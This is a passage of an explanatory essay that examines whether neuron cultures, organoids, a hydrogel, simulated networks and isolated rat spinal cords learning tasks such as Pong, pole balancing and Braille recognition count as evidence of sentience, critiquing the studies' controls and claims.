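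The cultures did not clearly retain what they learned between sessions. In the experiment that varied the feedback, they showed no significant improvement from one day to the next and appeared to relearn the task each time. The team considers this unsurprising because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. The evidence therefore supports only an adjustment lasting minutes, which is less than learning a game usually implies.

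### Why a culture might avoid noise

The experiment's design came from the free energy principle, a theory that Karl Friston, one of the paper's co-authors, developed. It holds that any self-organising system that remains distinct from its surroundings tends to keep a quantity called variational free energy low. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, define it in a form equivalent to:

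$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\,\big] - \log p(o)$$

- *o* is what the system observes. For DishBrain, this is the pulses.
- *s* is the hidden state of the world behind the observation, such as where the ball is.
- *q*(*s*) is the system's current belief about that state, expressed as probabilities.
- *p*(*s*|*o*) is the belief that the system's internal model would support if it used the observation perfectly.
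- *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the current belief is from that ideal one. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise.
- *p*(*o*) is the probability that the model gives to the observation. Its negative logarithm is called surprise and is large for improbable observations.

Because *D*<sub>KL</sub> is never negative, free energy is always at least as large as surprise. "Belief" and "surprise" are technical terms here, and a system can have both in this sense without having any experiences.

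Suppose a pulse is equally likely to come from any of the eight electrodes. The best possible model gives each electrode a probability of 1/8, so the surprise is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, for every pulse, and learning can't reduce the average below that. But if a model has learned to give the hit signal a probability of 99%, the surprise when that signal arrives is only about 0.01 bits.

A system can reduce free energy either by improving its beliefs and model or by acting to get more predictable observations. Only action can help with random noise, so a culture that follows the principle should come to favour firing patterns that put the paddle in the ball's path. Friston's full theory, active inference, adds that a system chooses actions according to the free energy it expects them to bring later. This matters because a miss comes some time after the movements that caused it.

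The principle does not explain how the neurons would do this. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the rapid, regular pulses after a hit could strengthen the connections in use, while the random pulses after a miss could disrupt them. This is a fairly ordinary account of how connections change with activity, and it could be correct even if the culture had no model of its surroundings.

To test the theory more directly, the team measured the entropy of the cultures' firing, which here means how hard it was to predict whether a small group of electrodes would record a spike. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as the theory predicted, but it rose even further after a silent miss, when there were no pulses. The variability of a culture's firing is also only an indirect measure of how surprising its input is. Kagan and colleagues call their findings supportive but not conclusive, which seems right,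 since several simpler rules also predict that the cultures would improve.

### The argument over "sentience"

The paper concludes that a single layer of neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior". "Sentient" here means only that the neurons adapt to their input, not that they feel anything.

Thirty researchers objected in the same journal. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote that the DishBrain paper had brought positive media coverage and a widespread negative reaction from scientists. The reply by Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, indicates that the critics accused the team of overselling its work, using unsupported terms and leaving out earlier research. They also worried that misunderstandings would drive the ethical debate.

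In their reply, Kagan and colleagues say they chose the word to be "deflationary and principled". Work on the free energy principle already gives everyday words technical meanings, and they had added a clear definition of sentience after comments on an earlier draft. They point out that researchers have used at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and propose that papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms. They also say less than 9% of the response to their work was negative. This figure does not really answer Balci and colleagues, whose complaint was about the reaction of scientists in particular.

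The critics have the better case about the word "sentience". A program that learns Pong from numbers also responds to its input through adaptive internal processes, and it would be hard to exclude the program on the grounds that pulses in a dish are sensory impressions and numbers are not. Most readers of the title would have taken the word to mean something much stronger, and a word such as "adaptive" would have conveyed the intended meaning without that risk.

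The charge of overselling is also partly fair. The press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, included the line "Live biological neurons show more about how a brain works than AI ever will". Nothing in the experiment supports a claim that broad, although the reply says the team took care to avoid hype. Kagan's own statement in the release was more careful, referring to "something that resembles intelligence".

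None of this affects whether the cultures improved. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre accepted the result and called it "super cool", but was not surprised by it, because networks of neurons in the brain adapt to input in the same way. On this view, the dishes show simple circuit responses. Someone could accept every measurement in the paper and still reject its title. Someone could also defend the definition while doubting that unpredictability drove the learning.

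Kagan and colleagues make a weak case that their work is the first to establish goal-directed adaptive behaviour in neurons outside an animal. Their own reference list includes a 2008 paper by Bakkum, Chao and Potter whose title describes an embodied cortical network in a "goal-directed learning task". In their reply to critics, they admit that their introduction left out work the critics had identified, which they attribute to lack of space. DishBrain did add a faster and denser interface, a familiar game and many more controls.

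### Network activity during play

Habibollahi and colleagues, including researchers at Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, have since studied whether playing Pong brings a network close to a "critical" state, in which each active neuron sets off, on average, one more. Below that point, bursts of activity soon die out, and above it they keep growing. Some theorists think brains process information best near this point.

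The branching ratio, the average number of neurons that each active neuron set off, was 0.914 at rest and 0.956 during play with the standard signals. If each spike leads to *m* more on average, a single spike starts a cascade of about 1/(1 − *m*) spikes in total, so this small difference roughly doubles the cascade, from about 12 spikes at rest to 23 during play. Two other measures of closeness to the critical state changed in the same direction. A classifier using all three measures could tell play from rest with 92% accuracy.

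Resting cultures received no pulses, so the classifier may have reached this accuracy by detecting little more than whether the electrodes were switched on. The researchers attribute the change to structured information, but every condition with pulses also had structure, so they cannot separate the effect of structure from the effect of the pulses themselves. The measures were only weakly related to skill. The strongest correlation with hits per miss was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between sessions.

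The no-feedback cultures had a branching ratio of 0.960, even though they did not play significantly better than resting ones. So the network can move towards the critical state without reward or penalty for its actions. Habibollahi and colleagues mention research linking near-critical activity in the brain to consciousness. It is doubtful that such activity is also a sign of consciousness in a dish, but if it were, these results would suggest that giving the cultures input mattered much more than giving them a goal.

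Khajehnejad and colleagues looked instead at which parts of a culture fired together. They selected 30 recording sites that best represented each network and compared the first two minutes of a session with the last two. During play, correlations between sites grew stronger on average, and the network became less divided into separate clusters. At rest, neither changed significantly. The changes during play would be expected if distant groups of neurons were starting to work together on the task, but the comparison with rest again does not show how much of the change came from stimulation alone.

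### Comparison with deep reinforcement learning

The same paper compares the cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train artificial neural networks by rewarding successful actions. Khajehnejad and colleagues gave each algorithm 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in one session, and repeated the training from 150 random starting points. The cultures had the longest rallies on average, and only their average rose significantly. The researchers conclude that the cultures are more "sample efficient", meaning they learn more from the same number of attempts.

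Seventy rallies is very little training for algorithms of this kind. When the researchers trained them on images of the game for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. That is consistent with the claim about efficiency, but the seventy-rally comparison was also unfair because the algorithms received poor information.

In the image version, the algorithms received the difference between two successive frames, which the researchers acknowledge made every algorithm noticeably worse. A second version replaced the image with the positions of the ball and paddle but again supplied only the change since the previous frame, so the algorithms had information about how the ball and paddle were moving but not where they were. A third version used the ball's position and left out the paddle's. If DishBrain's pulses encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle, the cultures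 had the information that these algorithms lacked. The networks in the second and third versions also had no hidden layers, so they could learn only very simple rules.

The researchers varied settings such as the learning rate without changing the overall result. They also tested a program based on active inference, which learned faster than the standard algorithms. A fairer test would give every learner the ball's position relative to the paddle. Until someone runs that test, the comparison shows only that cultures can improve slightly within 70 rallies and that these algorithms, with these inputs, mostly did not.

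## A hydrogel, a simulated network and a severed spinal cord that also learn from feedback

Improvement at Pong is good evidence of experience only if systems without experience rarely improve in the same way. Researchers have tested three systems that few people consider conscious: a piece of polymer gel, a simulation of 100 neurons, and the lower spinal cord of rats, surgically cut off from the brain. All three improved at a task or adjusted their behaviour to feedback, though for different reasons.

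### A gel that plays Pong

Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected discs of polyacrylamide gel to a version of Pong. The gel is a water-filled mesh of polymer chains and contains no cells. An electric field pulls ions (charged particles) through the mesh fairly quickly, and they drag water with them, so parts of the gel swell. When the field stops, the ions take much longer to spread out again. "Memory" here means only that the gel's state depends on where recent fields were applied.

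The team first showed this with two neighbouring pairs of electrodes. One pair applied 20 volts at intervals. The other applied a steady 2 volts and measured the current, which rises as ions gather nearby. The current began at 0.8 milliamps, jumped to 2 when the 20-volt field came on, and then climbed to 2.4. It fell to 0.8 when the field went off. When the field returned, the current went straight to the level it had reached before and kept rising.

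For Pong, the team divided the screen into six regions and stimulated a different part of the gel for each one. Three other electrode pairs, representing the top, middle and bottom of the screen, measured the current. Software drew a parabola through the three readings and put the paddle at its peak, the estimated point of highest ion concentration. The team made 21 runs and analysed the first 2,000 seconds of each, because electrolysis gradually broke the gels down.

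The average rally grew from 4.3 hits to 5.1 over about 29 minutes, which means the paddle went from returning about 81% of balls to about 84%. The team reports a p-value of 0.0004 for the difference between early and late rallies, but the test pools rallies from all the runs, so the p-value, like DishBrain's, probably overstates the evidence.

Most of the gel's skill was present early on. A paddle moving at random would return about a third of the balls, because it covers a third of the screen's height. The software's formula also helped, since even random readings would send the paddle to the very top or bottom more than half the time, and the ball arrived near the top and bottom more often than in the middle. But the formula was not enough by itself, as rallies rarely exceeded two hits when the team disconnected the stimulation.

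Unlike DishBrain, the gel received no special signal after a hit or a miss. The goal was built into the formula for moving the paddle, because stimulation attracted ions to the part of the gel that represented the ball's position and the software moved the paddle to wherever it estimated there were the most ions. DishBrain's software had no rule for following the ball, and its cultures did not improve significantly when hits and misses had no consequences.

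The experiment also does not show whether the gel needed a closed loop. Strong and colleagues treat the disconnected gel as their open-loop control, but disconnecting it removed both the feedback and all information about the ball. A gel stimulated with a recording of another gel's game might have accumulated ions in similar places. If so, its readings would have followed the ball equally well.

Strong told Physics World that the team had demonstrated memory and would next test whether the gel also learns. The University of Reading's title, *Hydrogel brain learns to play pong*, less cautiously describes the result as learning. ScienceAlert's comparison of the gel's memory to the marks a crumpled pillow leaves on a cheek is about right.

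### How a network can learn to end a stimulus

The neurons that Shahaf and Marom trained had to change to succeed. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* explains their result with spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that applies to each connection separately. A connection becomes stronger if the first neuron fires shortly before the neuron it connects to, and weaker if it fires shortly after. Both effects are largest when the spikes are close together, and matter mostly within about 20 milliseconds. Biologists have found this plasticity in animals from insects to humans.

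Suppose a stimulus makes an input neuron fire every 10 milliseconds. The input neuron connects to two output neurons, A and B, and both connections start with a strength of 5. Whenever A fires, the experimenter switches the stimulus off for a second or more. B's firing has no effect on the stimulus. With settings like those in the simulations, two spikes that are Δt milliseconds apart change a connection by:

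$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} +0.1 \times 0.95^{\Delta t} & \text{if the input neuron fires first} \\ -0.1 \times 0.95^{\Delta t} & \text{if the output neuron fires first} \end{cases}$$

Now suppose A and B each sometimes fire 4 milliseconds after an input spike, but on separate occasions. For simplicity, we count only the nearest input spike before and after each firing.

1. When either neuron fires, its connection gains 0.1 × 0.95⁴, or 0.081, because the input spike came first.
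2. If B fired, the stimulus continues and the next input spike comes 6 milliseconds later. B's connection loses 0.1 × 0.95⁶, or 0.074, which cancels most of the gain.
3. If A fired, the stimulus stops. No input spike follows soon enough to weaken the connection, so A's connection keeps its whole gain.

| Connection | Gain per firing | Loss per firing | Strength after 50 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
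| To A, which ends the stimulus | 0.081 | 0 | 9.1 |
| To B, which does not | 0.081 | 0.074 | 5.4 |
| To B, if weakening is slightly stronger | 0.081 | 0.085 | 4.8 |

The input neuron now makes A fire more readily, so the stimulus ends sooner. If A's firing instead switched the stimulus on, input spikes would follow A's spikes, and the same rule would weaken the connection to A. A network can therefore learn to avoid a stimulus without any part of it representing the stimulus as bad, or representing it at all.

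The example depends on A and B firing at different times. If the whole network fired in one burst, B's connection would strengthen along with A's. The researchers therefore had to suppress bursts in some of their simulations.

In one task, 18 of 20 simulated networks learned to make one group of neurons fire while another stayed quieter. None did so without stimulation. Networks also steered simulated robots whose sensors stimulated the network near walls. By the end, these robots spent 43% of their time near walls, compared with 64% for robots whose networks were stimulated constantly. When networks received the same average amount of stimulation as the first group, but regardless of the robot's position, their robots spent more than 80% of their time near walls. The learning therefore depended on when the stimulation came, not just on how much there was.

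*Neural Autopoiesis* (Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues, 2020) found similar behaviour in cultures of only 47 to 110 rat cells. The cultures controlled a virtual robot and began receiving pulses when it approached a wall. When the right firing turned the robot away and ended the pulses, the cultures produced that firing sooner with practice. They did not improve steadily when the pulses ended at random. In a harder task with a real robot, the cultures succeeded in only two of five experiments.

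Cultures that could not control the pulses changed in another way. The neurons that received the pulses directly kept firing as before, but the rest of the network responded less and less. The last row of the table shows how this could happen. Masumori and colleagues used a version of the rule in which weakening is slightly stronger and lasts slightly longer than strengthening. With their proportions, B's connection in this example loses a net 0.004 each time B fires, so an input that the network cannot control gradually loses its influence. They describe this as the network regulating the boundary between self and non-self, which makes a simple rule sound more sophisticated than it is.

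### Explaining DishBrain without free energy

Stimulation avoidance could explain part of DishBrain's result without requiring the culture to predict anything. A miss triggered four seconds of strong pulses, so the timing rule could weaken the connections behind the firing that had just left the paddle in the wrong place.

However, simple stimulation avoidance is probably not the whole explanation. A hit also triggered about 80 pulses, which a culture that only avoided stimulation should have avoided too. The movement that loses a ball can come well before the miss, outside the rule's short time window. The rule also doesn't explain why cultures did not learn to miss when a miss was followed by silence.

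That does not mean free energy is the right explanation, because the changes in connections that Kagan and colleagues suggest could also occur without it. An experiment could distinguish the two theories by giving long, strong but perfectly regular pulses after a miss and a few weak, random ones after a hit. Cultures should still learn to hit the ball if stimulation avoidance is right, but start to miss it if they mainly seek predictable input.

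Strong and colleagues also connect their gel to free energy, but they mean the thermodynamic quantity that falls as ions settle in an electric field. DishBrain draws on variational free energy, a different quantity, so the shared name is not evidence that gels and neurons learn in the same way. Strong and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

### Spinal cords cut off from the brain

James Grau's group at Texas A&M University studies rats whose spinal cords have been cut in the upper back. The lower part of the cord still controls the hind legs but cannot exchange signals with the brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the apparatus. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. Whenever one leg is extended, a wire on its paw touches salt water and completes a circuit, which triggers a shock to a muscle in that leg.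 The shock makes the leg bend and stops when the wire leaves the water.

Over 30 minutes, a rat with this arrangement, called the "master", holds its leg up for longer and longer and so receives less shock. *Role of Descending Serotonergic Fibers in the Development of Pathophysiology* describes the control, a "yoked" rat that is shocked whenever the master is, and for just as long, whatever the position of its own leg. The yoked rat's leg jerks at each shock, but the rat does not learn to hold it up.

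The researchers later gave the master and yoked rats control over the shocks and compared them with rats that had never been shocked. The master rats learned faster than the untrained rats, while the yoked rats failed to learn, even when the shocks went to the other leg. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, report that six minutes of uncontrollable shocks can block learning a day later. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which animals that could not escape earlier shocks fail to escape later ones even when they can. Spinal learning depends on NMDA receptors, which are important for many kinds of learning in the brain.

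A yoked rat is the closest living equivalent of a simulation's replay run, although its cord does not fire exactly as the master's does. The yoked cord also receives signals from its own leg that have no consistent relation to the shocks. The difference between the two rats therefore shows that control affects what a cord learns, but it does not show that control affects what a cord feels, if it feels anything.

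Grau and colleagues found that learning in the master rat's cord depended on the start of each shock, not its end, which counts against the idea that the cord learns from relief. The finding fits the part of the timing rule that weakens activity that brings on a stimulus, but it would also fit punishment by pain.

Part of the lasting change was outside the spinal cord. After training, a leg stayed up even when the researchers cut the nerve to its muscle or removed the part of the cord that had been necessary for learning. Later tests suggested that training had strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle.

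The isolated cord is also sensitive to predictability. In one experiment, 900 shocks at irregular intervals impaired later learning, but 900 at regular intervals did not. This was still true when the researchers randomly left out half of the regular shocks, as long as the rest kept their original timing. The benefit of regularity disappeared when they disconnected the circuit that produces the rhythm of stepping from the part of the cord that learns. So even if unpredictability drove the learning in DishBrain, that would not distinguish the cultures from a spinal cord without a brain.

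### Learning that does not require sentience

People with a complete spinal cord injury in the chest region feel nothing below the waist. This does not strictly prove that the isolated cord itself feels nothing, because the cord has no way to report anything.

*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a paper on whether fish feel pain, explicitly assumes that animals with brains need them for sentience. It argues that a response does not prove sentience if it can also occur in a severed spinal cord, a plant, a mammal without its cerebrum, or a person unaware of the stimulus. Such responses include withdrawing from harm, learning that one stimulus predicts another, and adjusting a reflex to avoid shocks.

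The assumption could be wrong, since the experiments do not rule out that a severed cord suffers a little. But anyone who believes this because the cord learns would have the same reason to believe that a network of 100 simulated neurons suffers. If they gave the cord's learning more weight because the cord is alive, they would be relying partly on its biology.

The paper on fish considers operant learning more promising, by which it means acquiring an arbitrary new response. The severed cord only modified an existing reflex. Rats without a cerebrum could not learn to climb onto a platform to escape water, but rats that had lost only the cortex could. Grau and colleagues doubt that the distinction between new responses and modified reflexes is so sharp, because even pressing a lever for food builds on what rats already tend to do.

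Pong is hard to place on either side of that line. The link between firing and paddle movement is arbitrary, but the cultures only adjusted activity they would have produced anyway. The simulated networks also learned with output neurons that had no special connection to the task, so an arbitrary link is not enough to indicate sentience.

### Whether living neurons make a difference

A defender of DishBrain could reply that living neurons are a different kind of thing from gels, so the same behaviour may mean something different in each. A toy that cries when dropped does not weaken a child's crying as evidence of pain. This is a good reply. The gel shows that improving at Pong does not require experience, but it improved for different reasons from a neuron culture, so it is little evidence of what happens inside one.

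The reply works less well against the spinal cord, which is made of living neurons and has circuits that process harmful stimuli. If the defender answers that only cortical neurons count, then the main reason for thinking that a culture might be sentient is the kind of tissue it contains, and that reason applies before the culture plays Pong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a culture is sentient. They expect 90% of sentient cultures to improve at Pong, and 60% of cultures without sentience. If the culture improves, the chance becomes:

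$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.6} \approx 1.5\%$$

Someone more impressed by living neurons might start with a 5% probability that the culture is sentient, and the same result would raise that to about 7%. In both cases, the probability rises little because a culture without sentience would probably improve too. Improvement at Pong would be strong evidence of sentience only if cultures without it rarely learned, which is hard to believe given the results from the severed cords and the simple timing rule.

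### A simulated fragment that learns a game

A simulated fragment may likewise well learn a simple game even without sentience, if the software includes spike-timing-dependent plasticity and the feedback comes at the right moments. Randomly connected networks of 100 model neurons have learned simple tasks. Whether a simulation could have experiences at all is a separate question.

Developers could check how much the copied wiring contributes by running the same game on a scrambled copy, with the same neurons and learning rule but shuffled connections. If the scrambled copy learned equally well, developers could infer almost nothing from the faithful copy's success about what is special in the original circuit. If only the faithful copy learned, its wiring would matter for the task. That would be a reason to study what the circuit does, though it would not show that the copy feels anything.

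Harder tasks might provide better evidence. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* discusses people with blindsight, who can respond to objects they report not seeing. They can reach around an obstacle, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it is shown. A task that requires a fragment to use information after such a delay would therefore be more interesting than Pong. But researchers have not established that these tasks require consciousness, and even if they do, a task with neutral images would not test for feelings.

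Failure to learn would not be good evidence against sentience either. If a developer fixed the strength of every connection, the fragment could no longer learn through the timing rule, but for the next second or so its neurons would fire almost exactly as they would have with the rule on. If the fragment had been having experiences, it would be strange for them to stop at once just because its connections could no longer change.

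## Organoids trained on tasks and connected to virtual bodies and robots

Researchers began using organoids for tasks later than flat cultures, and the early experiments set no goal for the tissue. In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University turned recordings of spoken vowels into pulses, delivered them to an organoid and trained a computer to recognise the vowels from the organoid's responses. The New York Times reported that this system, Brainoware, did fairly well after two days of training. The training changed how the computer interpreted the responses, and the organoid received no feedback on whether the answers were right.

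### Balancing a pole

Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave mouse cortical organoids a scored task in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, first posted in December 2024. The organoids had to balance a pole hinged to a cart in a computer simulation. Their firing pushed the cart left or right, and an attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

The team first located neurons from their spontaneous firing, then stimulated each one 50 times to see which others responded. From these results they picked two input neurons and two output neurons, preferring pairs with a strong direct connection. The pole's angle from vertical, θ, set how many pulses per second each input neuron received:

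$$f_1 = [7(0.15 - \sin\theta)]^2, \qquad f_2 = [7(0.15 + \sin\theta)]^2$$

In the preprint, the 7 is outside the square, but the pulse rates given there only follow if it is inside. With the pole upright, both neurons received about 1.1 pulses per second. At 16 degrees, one received 8.9 and the other 0.8. Software then compared the recent firing of the two output neurons and pushed the cart towards one side with a force of up to 10 newtons. The pulses carried no direct information about the pole's speed or the cart's position.

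Training signals came only after an attempt had failed, and only if the average of the last five attempts was below the average of the last 20. They were 300-millisecond trains of pulses to neurons other than the input and output ones. In the random condition, software picked five neurons by chance. In the adaptive condition, it picked a pair using a small reinforcement learning algorithm, which kept a value *V* for each candidate signal and updated it after every attempt:

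$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(R - V)\,E$$

*R* is the number of seconds the pole stayed up. *E* is 1 for a signal the software has just used for the first time, and is multiplied by 0.3 with each later attempt. The software chose each signal with a probability proportional to its value. Suppose ten signals each have a value of 10, and the next attempt lasts 30 seconds. The value of the signal just used rises to 16, that of a signal used one attempt earlier rises to 11.8, and the chance of choosing the first signal again goes from 10% to about 15%. Robbins compared the algorithm to "an artificial coach" in AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026).

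The team ran 15-minute cycles of attempts, usually with 45 minutes of rest between cycles. The table shows the share of cycles that met the team's standard for proficiency. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the preprint.

| Training signals | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
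| Adaptive only | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

The team's university, UC Santa Cruz (2026), gives the last figure as 46% in its announcement of the published paper and calls it a success rate. A cycle counted as proficient if the best tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1% of results from a simulated random controller. The term "success rate" is therefore easy to misread, because an organoid could drop the pole early in most of its attempts and still have a proficient cycle.

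The university compares 46% proficient cycles under adaptive training with 4.5% under random training, but the 46% came from separate experiments that used adaptive training throughout. When the team alternated the conditions, 21 of 92 adaptive cycles were proficient (23%), compared with three of 68 random cycles (4%). Even then, the choice of neurons was not the only difference, because random signals went to five neurons and adaptive signals to two. Random pairs would have been a better control. The cycles also came from only 16 organoids. Still, the difference is large, and it would be surprising if none of it came from the adaptive training.

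Performance also depended on which neurons the researchers chose for input and output. If an organoid never kept the pole up for ten seconds in the first cycle, they picked different ones. The strength of the direct connections between the chosen neurons accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance between experiments.

The rules for converting the pole's angle into pulses and the organoid's firing into force stayed fixed, so any improvement beyond chance had to come from changes in how the organoid responded. According to AZoLifeSciences, the drugs NBQX and APV abolished learning. Both block glutamate receptors, which fits with learning at the synapses, but they would also stop signals from crossing between the input and output neurons. Without those signals, the organoid could not balance the pole even if it could still learn. The algorithm also learned which pulses helped,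 and it kept the only record of how well the organoid was doing.

The gain was brief. Robbins described it to ScienceAlert as "short-term learning", and according to a copy of the university's release on the Lifeboat Foundation website, the organoids seem to "forget" most of what they learn. In the preprint, periods of good and bad performance lasted for hours, with no clear upward trend across them.

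### "Food" on a grid, and robot dogs

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a device that keeps a culture alive on an electrode chip, and rents access to others over the internet. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), the company and the Honda Research Institute Europe used the CL1 to steer a virtual agent. The study returned to flat cultures of human neurons.

The agent moved on a six-by-six grid and had to reach a square labelled "food". At each step it could move forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor gave one reading if the food's "odour" was strongest to the left, another if it was strongest in front, and a third if it was strongest to the right or behind. All the input electrodes pulsed together at a rate that encoded the reading. Three other regions of the chip each represented one action, and the agent took the action whose region fired most compared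 with its resting activity. The input electrodes were equally far from all three regions, so nothing in the layout linked a reading to the correct action.

If a step brought the agent closer to the food, the culture received five short, regular bursts at 100 hertz. Otherwise it received random pulses. The two signals had the same total length and the same strength per pulse, unlike DishBrain's, but they differed in both pulse rate and predictability. Zhou and colleagues did not compare these cultures with live ones that played without feedback signals, so the experiment does not show that the signals caused the learning.

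The team tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as pulse strength and frequency, on 26 cultures over some 4,000 hours, and ended up with 12 that worked consistently. They kept the settings fixed within each run. With the best 1% of settings, the share of steps with the correct action rose from 39% in the first episode of 30 steps to 53% in the fifth, where chance is 33%. Because the team picked the best settings by their results, luck inflates these scores. But luck alone would not produce a rise from one episode to the next, and the share also rose with the best 10% of settings, from 35% to 42%. Chips with no cells produced the correct action only about 10% of the time and hardly improved.

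When the researchers reanalysed the best recordings with left and right swapped, about two thirds of the improvement remained, so the cultures had mostly learned when to go forward rather than which way to turn. The reward may explain this. The odour's strength depended on distance, so a turn on the spot would not have changed it, and even a correct turn would have brought random pulses.

In these runs the tissue did the learning, because everything else was fixed. But software also did a kind of learning in the long search for good settings. The cultures collected 18% to 25% more reward than a small artificial network with the same amount of practice. The team had tuned that network too, trying about 9,500 combinations of settings.

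McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, connects the same partners with the control of a robot dog, but Zhou and colleagues used no robot in their experiments and mention robotic control only as a possible application. *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* describes a link between an actual four-legged robot and cortical organoids. When the robot's laser sensor detected an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, a computer stimulated the tissue with a preset pattern of light. The tissue did not have to detect the obstacle itself, and it received the same pattern each time. Any response to the light is enough for an organoid to complete such a loop, so connecting tissue to a real robot does not necessarily give it richer input than a game does.

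### Who was playing Doom?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder, said in *Living computers* (Michael's Newsletter) that the company had not run the experiment. Sean Cole, a computer science student at the University of Sussex, had built it with the company's tools. Buntz (2026) reports in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* that the company's Alon Loeffler compared the neurons' play to a beginner's.

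In Cole's system, an encoder turns the state of the game into pulses, and a decoder turns spikes into actions. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the decoder and, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify, also trains the encoder by default. In notes that Buntz quotes, Cole warns that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that the software may learn to play the game by itself.

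Cole nevertheless argues, in notes reproduced on Mintlify, that the neurons did the learning. The version in the video used a simple decoder that only took weighted sums of the spikes. When Cole replaced the real spikes with random ones, or with none, the system did not learn.

This test shows that information about the game passed through the neurons, but not that the neurons did more than relay it. With no spikes, every weighted sum is zero, so the decoder cannot prefer any action. Random spikes contain no information about the game, so no decoder could learn from them either. The trained encoder could have learned which pulses produce useful spikes, even if the culture itself learned nothing. Cole replies that neurons are not static and respond differently to the same pulse at different times, which is true, but those changes are not necessarily improvements.

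A better test would replace the neurons with an electronic filter that converts pulses into spikes in a fixed way. If the system learned Doom equally well, the culture's capacity to change would have contributed nothing. Developers can easily check this in a simulated fragment by freezing every connection inside it, retraining the encoder and decoder, and seeing whether the score falls. Without that check, a video of a fragment playing a game is little evidence about the fragment itself.

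### Reading Braille without feedback

In October 2026, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, a team in Bristol, published *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, a study in which human forebrain organoids helped to identify Braille letters. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over all 26 letters, ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. The team divided the sensor's surface into eight areas and turned the activity in each into pulses at one of an organoid's eight electrodes. A standard classification program then guessed the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode over the next half second.

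The program was right 61% of the time on average with one organoid and 83% with three, while guessing would be right about 4% of the time. But it reached 82% when the researchers gave it the pulse settings directly, without any organoids. Nearly all of the information was already in the pulses, and a single organoid lost some of it.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids still helped, because accuracy with three of them held up better when they corrupted half of the channels:

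| Type of corruption | Three organoids | Pulse settings only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 55% |
| Uniform noise | 82% | 67% |
| Missing values | 72% | 59% |
| Outliers | 68% | 65% |

However, the researchers added the corruption to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never received a noisy letter and cannot have cleaned one up. Three organoids responding to the same letter also provide some redundancy, which would help the program cope with damaged channels. The program did all of the learning, and the organoids received no feedback.

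### Three connected organoids

Yoshiho Ikeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo also used no task loop, but its tissue did change. In an experiment described by Starr (2026) in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, Chow and colleagues placed one, two or three human organoids on a chip and left them for more than two weeks to grow connections. Each day for another two weeks, the team stimulated two sites 100 times each and recorded the activity elsewhere. In the networks of three, they stimulated one site in each of two organoids and recorded from the third. In the pairs, they stimulated both sites in one organoid and recorded from the other.

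The team used a machine learning program to identify which of two sites they had stimulated from the recorded activity. They had deliberately chosen sites with similar effects, and at first the program was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy stayed low with single organoids and pairs. With networks of three, the two signals became steadily easier to distinguish, and the responses became faster and more stable. Unstimulated networks of three did not develop in the same way.

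The researchers attribute the change to the network's division into modules. The layout may also have made the task easier, because in a three-organoid network each signal reaches the third organoid along its own route. Either way, repeated input reorganised the tissue over two weeks, so lasting change in neural tissue does not require a goal. The cart-pole organoids had a closed loop and a score but kept little of their improvement. If welfare concern depends on whether experience has shaped a system, open-loop stimulation could be enough to raise it.

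### Goals and self-maintenance

Every goal in these experiments came from a person. Robbins and colleagues decided that the pole should stay up, and the organoid would have been equally suited to knocking it down if the algorithm had been written to favor short attempts. Zhou and colleagues define reinforcing feedback as a signal that encourages outcomes "favorable (from the perspective of the designer)". The Tokyo networks had no target, and the researchers were interested in whether the two signals became distinguishable.

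By contrast, a bacterium that swims towards sugar burns the sugar to keep itself going, and dies if it finds none. This is self-maintenance, which means that a system's activity helps preserve the processes that produce it. The bacterium's survival needs, rather than an observer's score, therefore determine what counts as success.

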